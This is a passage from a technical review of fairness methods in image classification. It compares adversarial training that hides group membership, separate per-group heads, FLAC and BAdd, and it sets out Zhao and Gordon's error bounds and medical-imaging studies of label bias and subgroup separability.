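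*OxonFair* also compares the models' overall accuracy when each must find at least a given share of the true cases in each sex, so that no model can close the gap by missing more cases. Every method except the one that sets separate thresholds by sex meets this requirement by moving a single threshold that applies to everybody.

| True cases found in each sex | Ordinary | Adversarial | Separate heads | Thresholds by sex |
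|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At least 50% | 89.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| At least 75% | 84.5 | 82.4 | 86.2 | 87.3 |
| At least 90% | 77.6 | 75.2 | 79.8 | 81.8 |

Here separate heads beat ordinary training, and by a wider margin as the requirement becomes stricter. Their lower accuracy in the previous table may therefore come partly from a poorly placed threshold, which an engineer can correct. Adjusting an ordinary classifier's thresholds by estimated sex worked even better.

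*Information-Theoretic Bias Assessment Of Learned Representations Of Pretrained Face Recognition* (2021) compares separate heads with resampling, domain adaptation and disentanglement, which tries to separate group information from other features. Separate heads gave the most balanced average precision across groups.

Results for adversarial training are less consistent. In *Fairness Meets Cross-Domain Learning*, Iurada, Bucci and colleagues (2024) tested 14 methods from domain adaptation and related fields, along with three fairness methods. They ranked the methods by a score that increases with a smaller accuracy gap between groups and higher accuracy for the better-served group. On the 13 attributes that Zietlow and colleagues used, the adversarial gradient reversal method of Ganin and colleagues came second to a method that aligns the two groups by pushing their feature vectors towards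 the same length. Both improved slightly on ordinary training.

Iurada and colleagues did not test separate heads, so their study can't show which approach is better, but it does show that an adversary can help on CelebA. Their result may be better than Wang and colleagues' partly because they ran a separate experiment for each attribute. Wang and colleagues trained a single encoder to remove information about sex while also using it to predict 39 attributes, many of them closely tied to sex.

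### Digits, birds and cars

Other researchers have tested these methods on datasets deliberately built with a strong correlation. *BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit was assigned a colour, which appears in nearly all of that digit's training images. In the test set, every digit appears equally often with each colour.

The adversarial method tested, Learning Not to Learn, penalises features that reveal the colour. The tests also included FLAC, which reduces the colour information in the representation without using an adversary.

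Their own method, BAdd, trains a second network to recognise the colour and adds its features to the main representation during training. Learning the colour in the main encoder then does little to improve predictions. After this training, BAdd removes the added features and retrains the last layer. Separate heads similarly remove the benefit of using the group as a clue. The table gives accuracy in percent.

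| Training digits with their assigned colour | Ordinary | Learning Not to Learn | FLAC | BAdd |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 90.8 | 86.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| 99.5% | 79.5 | 72.5 | 96.8 | 97.3 |
| 99.7% | 62.5 | 57.2 | 95.8 | 96.3 |
| 99.9% | 11.8 | 18.2 | 89.4 | 91.7 |

Adversarial training did worse than ordinary training in three of the four cases, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments. It made almost no difference on a set of face photographs in which race or age correlated with gender.

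But FLAC and BAdd, which also aim for features that don't depend on colour, did very well. Sarridis and colleagues tested whether BAdd achieves this by giving the same digit ten different backgrounds and comparing the representations. Their average similarity was at least 0.97, where 1 means they point in the same direction. After ordinary training on the most skewed data, it was 0.42. So the poor results of adversarial training are not evidence against every method that tries to make features independent of the group.

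Sarridis and colleagues compared separate heads, which the *BAdd* experiments don't include, with FLAC and BAdd in the VB-Mitigator library. The datasets were a version of CelebA in which hair colour matches sex 90% of the time, bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, and car photographs with misleading backgrounds and nearby objects. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

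| Dataset | Separate heads | FLAC | BAdd |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA, blond hair | 84.9 | 84.3 | 89.0 |
| Birds | 91.6 | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Cars | 86.1 | 62.6 | 84.6 |

Separate heads and FLAC were nearly equal on the datasets with one misleading clue, but separate heads did far better on the cars. FLAC was at a disadvantage because it relied on a second network to recognise the misleading clues, whereas separate heads used the clue labels directly. Although separate heads beat adversarial training in other studies, they were not consistently the best of the 12 methods in the library, coming first on cars, tying for third on CelebA and coming eighth on birds.

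### Was the tuning equal?

Wang and colleagues made a substantial effort to get good results from the adversarial methods on CIFAR-10S. They set aside 10,000 training images to choose the settings, tried several combinations of layers and losses, and trained them for 500 passes through the data, compared with 200 for most other methods.

On CelebA, they searched extensively over the loss weights and the adversary's training time, then chose the model with the best average precision among those that had lowered a gender classifier's accuracy by at least 1%. This rule excluded an adversary with almost no influence, which would have matched ordinary training at about 74.7%. The 71.9% is therefore the best result they found when the adversary had a measurable effect.

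However, the probe described earlier showed that adversarial training only partly hid the domain on CIFAR-10S, so a more stable training method might have done better.

The later studies provide only partly independent confirmation. *OxonFair* relies heavily on Wang and colleagues' code, including their version of the uniform confusion loss, and Zietlow and colleagues used the same code for some of their methods. Mazumder and colleagues adopted Wang and colleagues' two adversarial losses. Any weakness in Wang and colleagues' adversarial training may also affect these studies.

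*OxonFair* gave every method the same network, learning rate and number of training passes, then kept the version with the highest validation accuracy. The methods still weren't equally well tuned, because adversarial training depends on a well-chosen weight λ and separate heads have no such setting. The toolkit's own method also had the advantage of choosing its thresholds to reduce the gap being measured.

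Churamani and colleagues also compared separate heads with a method that tries to remove information about sex from the features used to recognise facial expressions. Without mirror images in the training data, separate heads were 7 points more accurate for men and 13 points more accurate for women. With mirror images, the removal method was 1.3 points more accurate for men and 1.4 points less accurate for women, so its accuracy differed less between the sexes. Neither ranking is reliable, because Churamani and colleagues took the removal method's results from another paper instead of running it on their own network.

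Such differences can affect results more than the choice of method does. *BAdd* reports a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% on the bird photographs for GroupDRO, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest training loss. Sarridis and colleagues' VB-Mitigator experiments found 66.4% for GroupDRO on the same dataset. Those experiments mostly used the settings recommended in each method's original paper, without retuning every method for each dataset.

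## Why can hiding the group cost accuracy?

If blond hair is more common among women than among men, a classifier that calls equal shares of both sexes blond has to make mistakes, however good its features are. In the invented table from the first section, 20% of women and 4% of men are blond. A classifier that can recognise every blond person but has to call 12% of each sex blond must miss 80 of the 200 blond women and wrongly call 80 men blond, an error rate of 8% in each group. Calling 20% of each sex blond would move all the errors to the men, and calling 4% blond would move them all to the women. For any share between 4% and 20%, the two error rates add up to at least 16%, the difference between the base rates.

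In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon proved that if any classifier's predictions satisfy demographic parity, its error rates on the two groups sum to at least the difference in the groups' base rates.

### The proof

For group a, let b_a be the base rate, p_a the share of positive predictions and e_a the error rate. Correct predictions add equally to the number of positive labels and the number of positive predictions. Only mistakes can make the two totals differ, and each mistake changes the difference by one. Therefore

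|b_a − p_a| ≤ e_a.

Now think of the four rates as points on a line and travel from b_0 to b_1 by way of p_0 and p_1. By the triangle inequality, the detour can't be shorter than the direct route:

|b_0 − b_1| ≤ |b_0 − p_0| + |p_0 − p_1| + |p_1 − b_1|.

The first and last terms on the right are at most e_0 and e_1, and the middle term is the demographic parity gap. Rearranging gives

e_0 + e_1 ≥ |b_0 − b_1| − |p_0 − p_1|.

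Under exact parity, the last term is zero, which gives the theorem. At least one group must then have an error rate of at least half the base-rate difference. Under approximate parity, each point of remaining gap lowers the floor by one point. The classifier in the invented table has a gap of 18 points, more than the 16-point difference in base rates, so the floor is below zero and does not constrain the error rates.

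A second version concerns the representation. If d is the total variation distance between the groups' representations, no single head can have a parity gap above d, as explained earlier. Any such head therefore satisfies

e_0 + e_1 ≥ |b_0 − b_1| − d.

An adversary that reduces d also raises this floor. The abstract of the 2022 journal version compares the result to an "uncertainty principle".

The bound adds the two groups' error rates without weighting them by group size, so the overall error can be small even when the classifier does badly on a minority. If men were 10% of the people, a classifier that labeled 20% of each sex blond could be wrong about 16% of men but only 1.6% of everyone.

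### Adversarial training on the Adult data

Zhao and Gordon tested the trade-off on Adult, the census dataset for predicting high incomes. The base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, and the difference, 19.7%, is the floor under exact parity. They trained a network with three hidden layers, attached an adversary to the last one, and varied only the adversary's weight λ. The table gives percentages, and its last column is 19.7 minus the parity gap.

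| λ | Overall error | Sum of men's and women's error | Difference between them | Parity gap | Floor on the sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 27.8 | 11.6 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

With λ = 5, the adversary removed most of the parity gap and added 0.9 points to the overall error. Raising λ to 50 added another 3.5 points of error but removed only 0.4 points of the gap.

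The direction of these results agrees with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't explain their size. Even without an adversary, the errors sum to 27.5%, which is already above the floor for exact parity. Removing the last 0.4 points of the gap also didn't require losing so much accuracy. Anyone who had the λ = 5 model and knew each person's sex could have done it by changing the predictions for 0.4% of one sex, which would have raised the overall error by less than 0.3 points. Most of the loss at λ = 50 therefore came from the training method, not from an inherent conflict between parity and accuracy.

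The sums and differences also give each sex's error rate. The rate rose from 19.5% with no adversary to 23.6% at λ = 50 for men, and from 8.0% to 12.4% for women. Since only 11.3% of the women have high incomes, predicting a low income for every woman would have produced fewer errors among women than the λ = 50 model did.

The difference between men's and women's error rates fell only from 11.5 points to 11.2. Hiding sex therefore did almost nothing to make the model equally accurate for both.

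### When invariance brings error rates together

Zhao and Gordon also proved a positive result, which gives conditions under which hiding the group does bring the error rates together. For any head,

|e_0 − e_1| ≤ n_0 + n_1 + d + m.

Here n_a is the noise in group a, which is the error rate of the best possible decision rule for that group. The distance d is the same as before. The term m is how often the two groups' best rules disagree, measured among the people in each group separately and taking the smaller rate. If the noise is 1% in each group, the distance is 0.02, and the best rules disagree on 1% of people, the two groups' error rates can differ by at most 5 percentage points.

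The proof compares the head with each group's best rule. In group a, the head's error rate differs by at most n_a from the rate at which it disagrees with that group's best rule. Replacing one group's best rule with the other's changes the disagreement rate by at most m, and measuring the rate in the other group changes it by at most d.

Invariance makes d zero, but the other terms remain. Zhao and Gordon attribute the difference that persists on the Adult dataset to noisy labels and to the best prediction rule being different for men and women.

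Their two theorems are closely connected. The share of people to whom a group's best rule gives a positive prediction is within n_a of the group's base rate, and these shares differ between the groups by at most d + m. The right-hand side of the positive theorem therefore can't be smaller than the difference in base rates, whatever the representation. On Adult it is at least 19.7 points, while the ordinary network's error rates differed between the groups by only 11.5 points, so the theorem could not have guaranteed an improvement there. It is useful when base rates are close, as they were for the handwritten digits and their inverted copies in the first section.

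### What the bound means for separate heads

The version of the bound that uses d assumes that both groups use the same head. Domain-independent training breaks this assumption if the model uses the head for each example's known group, because the prediction then depends directly on the group as well as on the representation.

Suppose an encoder's only output for each photograph is the person's rank in hair lightness among people of the same sex, from 0 to 1. The ranks have the same distribution for men and women, so d is zero and no probe can identify sex from them. If the lightest-haired 20% of women and 4% of men are the blond ones, a women's head with a threshold of 0.80 and a men's head with a threshold of 0.96 make no mistakes. The version based on d would wrongly require error rates that sum to at least 16%.

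The version based on the parity gap still holds. The two heads have a gap of 16 points, so the floor is 16 − 16 = 0. The proof uses only labels and predictions, so the result applies equally to separate heads, to one head with a different threshold for each sex, and to a human decision-maker. Separate heads can avoid the accuracy loss from an invariant representation, but if an engineer also requires their predictions to satisfy demographic parity, the same floor applies to them as to any other model.

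If the heads' scores are added instead, every photograph goes through both heads in the same way, so the heads act as one and both versions apply. But domain-independent training doesn't push d towards zero. If the encoder keeps enough information about the group for d to exceed the difference in base rates, the floor based on d disappears.

The previous section suggested that the skew in CIFAR-10S's training images makes the adversary work against the task, and the bound shows how strongly. For more than two classes, the same proof works with the total variation distance between the groups' class frequencies in place of the difference in base rates. In the training data, each mostly-colour class makes up 19% of the colour images and 1% of the greyscale ones, and the reverse holds for each mostly-grey class, so the distance over all ten classes is 0.90. An encoder that hid the domain perfectly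 would therefore leave a single head with an average training error of at least 45%. On the test set, where every class is equally common in both domains, the bound is zero.

Separate heads avoid the conflict during training because each head can learn the class frequencies of its own domain. As another remedy, Zhao and Gordon suggest that future work could weight the training examples so that the base rates match.

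### Hiding the group only among people with the same label

CFair, the method with one adversary per label, is Zhao and colleagues' reply to the bound. If it works perfectly, both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR). The share of positive predictions in group a is

p_a = b_a·TPR + (1 − b_a)·FPR,

and subtracting one group's share from the other's gives

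parity gap = |b_0 − b_1| × |TPR − FPR|.

The gap grows as the classifier improves. For a perfect classifier, the gap equals the difference in base rates and the floor on the errors is zero. With a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the blond-hair example has a gap of 13.6 points and a floor of 2.4%. The actual error rates would be 6.0% for women and 5.2% for men.

A lower bound of zero doesn't guarantee that errors are rare, so Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound. Under equalized odds, the two groups' error rates sum to at most twice the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. A head that keeps both of those rates low is therefore accurate in both groups.

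Enforcing equalized odds can still reduce accuracy when the features are more informative about one group. The classifier in the invented table finds 90% of blond women but only 40% of blond men. If the men's photographs don't contain enough information to find more blond men without many false alarms, the simplest way to equalise the rates is to miss more blond women. CFair's accuracy fell as λ increased even on COMPAS, where it did best.

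### The best achievable trade-off

A floor on the sum of errors doesn't give the lowest error that an engineer could actually reach. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, calculate that minimum for demographic parity. With two classes, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each person, find the true probability of a positive label, given everything the classifier can see, including the group.
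2. For each possible rate p, give positive predictions to the share p of each group with the highest probabilities. No other choice at that rate makes fewer errors.
3. Choose the p that gives the lowest overall error, with each group weighted by its size.

With more classes, the second step becomes an optimal transport problem, which means finding the best way to turn one distribution into another. Here the task is to turn people's class probabilities into definite predictions with the lowest expected error.

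If the labels are perfectly predictable, the result reduces to Zhao and Gordon's bound with the groups weighted by size. Men make up 67.3% of the people in Adult. A perfect income classifier that had to satisfy parity would make the fewest errors by still predicting a high income for 31.0% of men and raising the rate for women to match. It would be right about every man and wrong about 19.7% of women, for an overall error of 6.4%. Minimising overall error under parity can thus put all the errors on the smaller group.

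Xian and colleagues let the classifier use the group at prediction time, so their minimum is also a limit for separate heads. One of their examples shows why a high minimum doesn't always mean that parity adds much error. Everyone in one group has a positive label, while the other group's labels are as random as coin tosses. Predicting "positive" for everyone satisfies parity and has error rates of 0% and 50%, which no classifier can improve on. The minimum is 50%, but parity adds none of that error, because it all comes from noise in the labels.

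True probabilities are unknown for real photographs, so others have estimated the limit from data. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, distinguish two limits. The label-space limit is the best accuracy at each level of fairness for an imaginary system that sees the true label and the group. The data-space limit is the best accuracy a model can reach from the available inputs. They estimate both by repeatedly training an encoder with a dependence measure similar to HSIC, using a different weight on fairness each time.

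They predicted high cheekbones on CelebA, with groups defined by sex and age, and employment in US census data, with age as the protected attribute. For equalized odds, the label-space limit stayed close to 100% accuracy at every level of fairness, since a perfect classifier satisfies that measure, but it did not stay that high for demographic parity. The data-space limit for equalized odds was about 20 points below the label-space limit when the fairness requirement was loose and about 40 points below it when the requirement was strict. Much of the lost accuracy is therefore due to information about the label that is missing from the inputs, which better data might supply.

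Existing methods often fell short of even the data-space limit. The next table gives results, in percent, for predicting sex on FairFace, a set of face photographs covering seven racial groups.

| Method | Accuracy, trained for equalized odds | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy, trained for parity | Parity gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial training | 91.6 | 3.0 | 92.5 | 6.1 |
| HSIC penalty | 93.4 | 2.1 | 91.4 | 5.9 |
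| Estimated data-space limit | 97.9 | 1.1 | 94.4 | 3.1 |

The estimate is more accurate and fairer than the two methods, so on this task the methods lost accuracy unnecessarily. However, Dehdashtian and colleagues computed the limits from all the images, without setting any aside for testing, so overfitting may account for part of the difference. They also can't guarantee that their training finds the true limit. A few models that other researchers had pretrained on much larger datasets did better than the data-space estimate for equalized odds on FairFace.

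Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, studies equalized odds in theory, measuring a model's usefulness by the mutual information between its prediction and the label. Its unfairness is the information the prediction carries about the group among people with the same label. The frontier is the greatest usefulness possible at each level of unfairness. If an engineer can choose at random between two models, and the output records which one made the prediction, the frontier is concave, so each further reduction in unfairness lowers the greatest possible usefulness by at least as much as the previous reduction of the same size.

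Xu also identifies conditions that make a trade-off between usefulness and equalized odds unavoidable. Suppose every group includes people with every label, and among people with the same label, the other inputs reveal nothing about the group. Then a model that satisfies equalized odds can't be more useful than the best model that ignores the group.

In the blond-hair example, knowing that blond hair is rarer among men helps a model classify photographs in which the hair colour is ambiguous. The model should more readily label such a person blond if she is a woman. But it will then mislabel non-blond women as blond more often than non-blond men, and miss blond men more often than blond women. The head for the known group uses this difference in base rates, so it can be more accurate than a model that ignores sex, but further from equalized odds.

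On Adult, Xu found that models exceeded the best usefulness measured without the group only when they violated equalized odds. The condition on the inputs is strict, however, and Xu acknowledges that raw data may not meet it. Photographs, for example, reveal sex in many ways besides hair colour. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) argues that the loss of accuracy depends on the fairness measure, and cites Hardt and colleagues' work as evidence that equalized odds reduces accuracy very little. The loss does depend on the measure, but Xu's result shows that equalized odds can't have such a small effect on every problem.

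### Equal base rates and unreliable labels

If base rates are equal, Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error is zero. Parity then needn't reduce accuracy when labels are perfectly predictable, because the perfect classifier already satisfies it. Parity can still reduce accuracy when labels are noisy. In an example from Xian and colleagues, a third of the people in each of two groups have positive labels. The input determines the label exactly in the first group but provides no information about it in the second.

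The most accurate classifier makes no mistakes in the first group and predicts "negative" for everyone in the second, where it is wrong a third of the time. If the groups are the same size, its overall error is 16.7%. But the classifier gives positive predictions to a third of the first group and none of the second. The best way to satisfy parity is to pick a random third of the second group for positive predictions. That raises the second group's error to 44.4% and the overall error to 22.2%, without helping anyone in the first group.

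All these limits assume unlimited data. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves that with a finite sample, no learning method can guarantee equal performance across groups on every problem, even when a perfectly fair and accurate rule exists. The sample may contain too little information about one group.

The bound measures error against the recorded labels, which may be wrong. Suppose 20% of both sexes are really blond, but annotators labelled four out of five blond men as not blond. The recorded base rates are then 20% for women and 4% for men. A classifier that is right about everyone calls 20% of each sex blond, so it satisfies parity. Measured against the labels, it is wrong about 16% of men and no women. This is the minimum error the bound allows under parity, and all of it comes from the labelling mistakes.

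When training data systematically misrepresent one group, a fairness constraint can even improve accuracy. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) examines when such constraints lead the learning algorithm to a classifier that is more accurate on the true distribution. An engineer who tested that classifier only on similarly biased data could mistake the improvement for a loss.

Biased labels also weaken the case for replacing parity with equalized odds, because equalized odds compares people who have the same label. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) analyses score thresholds when assessors misjudge the qualifications of one group. Thresholds that equalise true positive rates under the biased labels generally don't do so under the correct ones. Parity isn't affected in this way, because the share of positive predictions doesn't depend on the labels.

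## When does hiding the group help?

A group-invariant representation leaves out information about the group, so it should improve accuracy mainly when that information is misleading. In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones and colleagues gave a causal account of when group information misleads a model and tested it on medical images.

### Three sources of bias

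The account splits each input into features X_Z, which are caused by the underlying condition Z, and features X_A, which are caused by group membership. If the protected attribute is race, then in a photograph of a skin lesion, X_Z might be the lesion and X_A the colour of the surrounding skin. The label Y records Z, possibly with mistakes.

By their definition, a dataset is unbiased if the group features add nothing to what the condition's features already say about the label:

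P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z)

Three kinds of difference between groups can make this equation false. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives two medical examples of each, one that a model should learn and one it should ignore.

| Difference between groups | A model should learn it | A model should ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation: the condition looks different | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs | Clinics in different places refer patients for ultrasound at different stages of disease |
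| Prevalence: the condition is more common in one group | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to dermatology clinics distorts how common a skin disease appears in each racial group |
| Annotation: people label the condition differently | Doctors consider a patient's age when diagnosing osteoporosis | Software that extracts labels from radiology reports works better in English than in Spanish |

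Two examples in the same row can produce the same pattern in the data, so no algorithm can determine from the data alone whether to hide the group. If an expert judges that the difference will persist where people use the model, *No Fair Lunch* recommends ordinary training. When a brain scan doesn't show the patient's age clearly, it may even be worth giving the model the age or training a separate classifier for each age group.

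Suppose that 30% of lesions in the training data are cancerous in one group and 10% in the other, and that a particular appearance is four times as likely in a cancerous lesion as in a harmless one. For a lesion with that appearance, a model that can use group membership should estimate the probability of cancer at 63% in the first group and 31% in the second. If the groups are the same size, a model that can't use group membership should estimate 50% for both.

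If the test data have the same cancer rates, 63% and 31% are the right answers, and hiding the group makes the model worse. But if the difference came from unequal access to clinics, and the true rate is 20% in both groups, 50% is right for everyone.

### Why hiding the group can't help on matched data

Zemel and colleagues wanted a representation that loses group information and keeps everything else. Jones and colleagues defined these two properties. Let R_ord be the representation from ordinary training and R_inv the invariant one.

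- R_inv is effective if it removes something that ordinary training would have encoded. On the training data, I(A; R_ord) > I(A; R_inv) = 0.
- R_inv is harmless if it keeps everything in the input that helps predict the label. On the test data, I(Y; R_inv) = I(Y; X).

Their first lemma is that an invariant representation can be effective only if the training data are biased. They assume that ordinary training encodes only the features that help predict the label. In unbiased data the group features don't help, so ordinary training leaves them out and an adversary has nothing to remove.

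The second lemma is that an invariant representation can be harmless only if the test data are unbiased. Jones and colleagues argue that such a representation can depend only on X_Z. In biased test data, X_A holds further information about the label, and the representation has lost that information.

Together, the lemmas require biased training data and unbiased test data. If both sets come from the same distribution, no representation can be both effective and harmless.

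Both proofs have a gap. The first assumes that X_Z is independent of the group, which is true in the simplest unbiased case but doesn't follow from the definition. If hair colour is always obvious in a photograph, sex adds nothing to the prediction, so the data count as unbiased. But a representation containing only hair colour still gives a clue to sex, because more women than men are blond. Parikh and colleagues make a similar point about disease features that correlate with group membership. The second proof assumes that an invariant representation can't use group features, but Zhang and colleagues' model used group membership to cancel a difference between the groups.

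The conclusion doesn't require either step. If an invariant representation is harmless on matched data, it determines P(Y | X), the best available estimate of the label's probability. The representation has the same distribution in every group, so the estimate does too. If ordinary training encodes only that estimate, its representation is already invariant and contains no group information to remove.

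This argument still depends on the assumption about ordinary training. Jones and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail when a model has too little data or hasn't trained for long enough. Hiding the group might then help as a regulariser, a restriction that stops a model from learning accidental patterns. They doubt this effect matters much for large networks trained on large datasets.

But Wang and colleagues' network, which was trained only on colour images, still encoded the difference between colour and grey. The impossibility result doesn't cover surplus information of this kind, and removing it need not reduce accuracy.

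### How visible is the group?

Subgroup separability is how easily a model can predict the group from the raw input. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, measured it by training networks to predict sex, age (under 60, or 60 and over), and race or skin type. The table gives the AUC for each of their eleven combinations of dataset and attribute.

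| Dataset | Images | Sex | Age | Race or skin type |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PAPILA, photographs of the retina | 420 | 0.64 | 0.81 | |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | 9,958 | 0.72 | 0.80 | |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin conditions | 16,012 | | | 0.89 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 127,118 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| MIMIC, chest X-rays | 183,207 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Sex is almost unmistakable in a chest X-ray but hard to predict from a photograph of the retina. This affects what a model learns from biased labels, because

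P(Y | X) = Σ_a P(Y | X, a)·P(a | X).

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) identifies separability with the last factor, the probability of each group given the image. If the image reveals the group, that probability is close to 1 for one group, and the model can learn a different rule for each group. If the image reveals nothing about the group, the model applies the same average of the groups' rules to everyone.

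Suppose annotators have wrongly marked 25% of the diseased people in one group as healthy. In that group, an image that should get a 60% probability of disease gets 0.75 × 60% = 45% based on the training labels, so a model that can identify the group predicts "healthy". If the model can't identify the group and the two groups are the same size, it averages 45% and 60% to get 52.5% and correctly predicts "diseased" for both. But if the mislabelled group makes up 90% of the data, the average is 46.5%, and the model wrongly predicts "healthy" for both.

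In the separability study, Jones and colleagues made the same change to real training labels, marking 25% of one group's positive images as negative. For each combination, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them on the original labels. No combination with a separability AUC below 0.9 showed a statistically significant loss of accuracy. At higher separability, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

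For sex in MIMIC, however, the correctly labelled group also lost accuracy. Jones and colleagues think the model had learned separate rules for men and women, which left it fewer examples to learn each from. Using a separate head for each group also leaves fewer examples to train each head.

They also froze the encoders and trained new final layers to predict the group. After training on the altered labels, the group was easier to predict from the representations when it was easier to predict from the images, but this association was not significant after training on the original labels. This fits the idea that ordinary training encodes the group when doing so helps, though eleven combinations are too few to rule out a weaker association with the original labels.

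Low separability can also hide label errors, because measures that compare groups won't detect errors that reduce accuracy equally in every group. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* reports the same pattern in models that outline objects in images. It also reports that systematic label errors push the groups' representations further apart, so these errors may cause part of the separation in a trained model.

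The size of the mislabelled group matters too. Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, trained networks to recognise dense breast tissue in mammograms. They grouped the mammograms by scanner manufacturer, which a network could identify perfectly. In one group at a time, they relabelled 30% of the patients in the lower of two dense categories as not dense.

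When the errors affected Fujifilm scanners, which produced 2.7% of the images, the true positive rate for those scanners fell from 92.3% to 75.0% and barely changed for the others. When the errors affected Hologic scanners, which produced 89% of the images, every manufacturer's images showed the features for dense tissue shifting towards those for non-dense tissue. The same thing happened with randomly assigned groups that no network could tell apart. So a network can apply a large group's errors to everyone even when it could easily tell the groups apart.

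### The 660 training runs

Jones and colleagues ran the main test of their causal account on the same eleven combinations, treating the original data as unbiased. They made three biased versions of each training set by changing half of the positive images in one group (women, people aged 60 and over, non-white patients or people with darker skin). They blurred these images slightly to create a presentation difference, deleted them to create a prevalence difference, or relabelled them as negative to create an annotation difference.

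They compared three methods: ordinary training; Learning Not to Learn, the adversarial method that usually did worse than ordinary training on coloured digits; and CFair, which hides the group only among people with the same label. With four versions of the data, eleven combinations and five repeats, this made 660 runs.

When the training and test images both came from the original data, adversarial training reduced accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in all eleven combinations. This agrees with the impossibility result. Accuracy fell most where separability was lowest. Jones and colleagues suggest that faint signs of the group may be more entangled with signs of disease, so that removing the former damages the latter.

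They then trained on the biased versions and tested on the original data. Adversarial training beat ordinary training only when the bias came from blurring and separability was high, and the group with the blurred images benefited. It helped little after deletion or relabelling. Averaged over the three kinds of bias, adversarial training helped the disadvantaged group without hurting the other when separability was high, but substantially hurt both groups when separability was low. The association between separability and the change in accuracy was statistically significant.

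These results contradict some of the earlier advice from Jones and colleagues in *No Fair Lunch*. They expected adversarial training to suit unfair differences in prevalence, and doubted that anything except better data could generally correct unfair differences in presentation.

Base rates may explain part of the result. In MIMIC, 71% of men's images and 67% of women's are positive. Deleting half of the women's positive images lowers their base rate to 50%, and relabelling half lowers it to 34%. Training with an adversary then conflicts with fitting the training labels, for the reason given in the previous section, whereas blurring doesn't change the base rates. But this can't be the whole explanation, because CFair allows base rates to differ and it showed the same trends.

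The effect of separability is also hard to isolate. All six combinations with an AUC above 0.9 come from the two chest X-ray datasets, each with more than 127,000 images. The other five come from much smaller datasets of other image types, so dataset size or image type could explain some of the pattern. Jones and colleagues also used the same adversary weight λ for every dataset, which may have been too strong for the small ones. About 91% of the CheXpert images are positive, so a model could reach about 91% accuracy on that dataset by predicting disease for everyone.

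*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* later reported that aligning the groups' features did not beat ordinary training when the labels were biased, and could cause levelling down.

### Why did CIFAR-10S turn out differently?

In CIFAR-10S, a network can easily tell colour images from grey ones, and the test set removes the link between colour and class. Adversarial training to hide the domain still did worse than ordinary training, so those two conditions are not enough to make hiding it worthwhile.

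One explanation, from *No Fair Lunch*, is that turning an image grey changes how its class looks. This presentation difference makes it hard to remove the domain without damaging information about the class. Two results count against this explanation. In the later medical experiments, adversarial training did best when there were presentation differences. The network trained on greyscale images also recognised colour images well, so the classes can't look very different in the two domains.

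A better explanation is that CIFAR-10S mostly has a prevalence difference. Its training data, described in the previous section, is much more imbalanced than a dataset missing half of one group's positive images. The failure then matches the medical results, where adversarial training helped little after those images were deleted. The coloured digits on which Learning Not to Learn did badly have the same structure.

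Even so, some methods can work well despite a strong prevalence difference, as FLAC and BAdd did on those digits. In addition, the earlier probe showed that the adversaries on CIFAR-10S only partly hid the domain.

### Hiding the wrong group

Hiding a group can also fail when the group isn't the cause of the problem. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex. Resampling the data by sex did not close the gap. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and heart-monitor wires as signs of disease, and that these objects were not equally common in men's and women's images. When researchers balanced the test data for them, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

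Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation with CheXpert images. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the misleading clue was a pacemaker. In the training data, the presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of one sex's images and 80% of the other's. In the test data, pacemakers and diagnoses were unrelated. The table shows the results of ordinary training.

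| Measure | Data with the training bias | Unbiased test data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy (%) | 89.8 | 65.9 |
| Gap between the sexes (points) | 11.6 | 5.2 |
| Gap between patients with and without pacemakers (points) | 5.8 | 22.0 |

An engineer who saw only the biased data would probably try to hide sex, since that gap was twice as large. But hiding sex doesn't stop a model from relying on pacemakers. Separate heads for men and women have the same weakness, because a pacemaker is a useful clue within each sex.

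Alloula and colleagues ran similar tests on digits, CelebA faces and online comments. Separate heads and CFair both generally did best when the groups reflected the misleading clue. On the X-rays, separate heads for patients with and without pacemakers raised the AUC by 0.07. Grouping by the other attribute, such as sex, consistently made both methods worse than ordinary training, by as much as 0.14 for CFair on the digits.

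Methods that reweighted the training examples improved on ordinary training more than separate heads or CFair did. The comparison may understate how well separate heads can perform, because Alloula and colleagues used the most confident head's prediction instead of adding the heads' scores, which worked better in Wang and colleagues' tests.

### Hiding the group within each label

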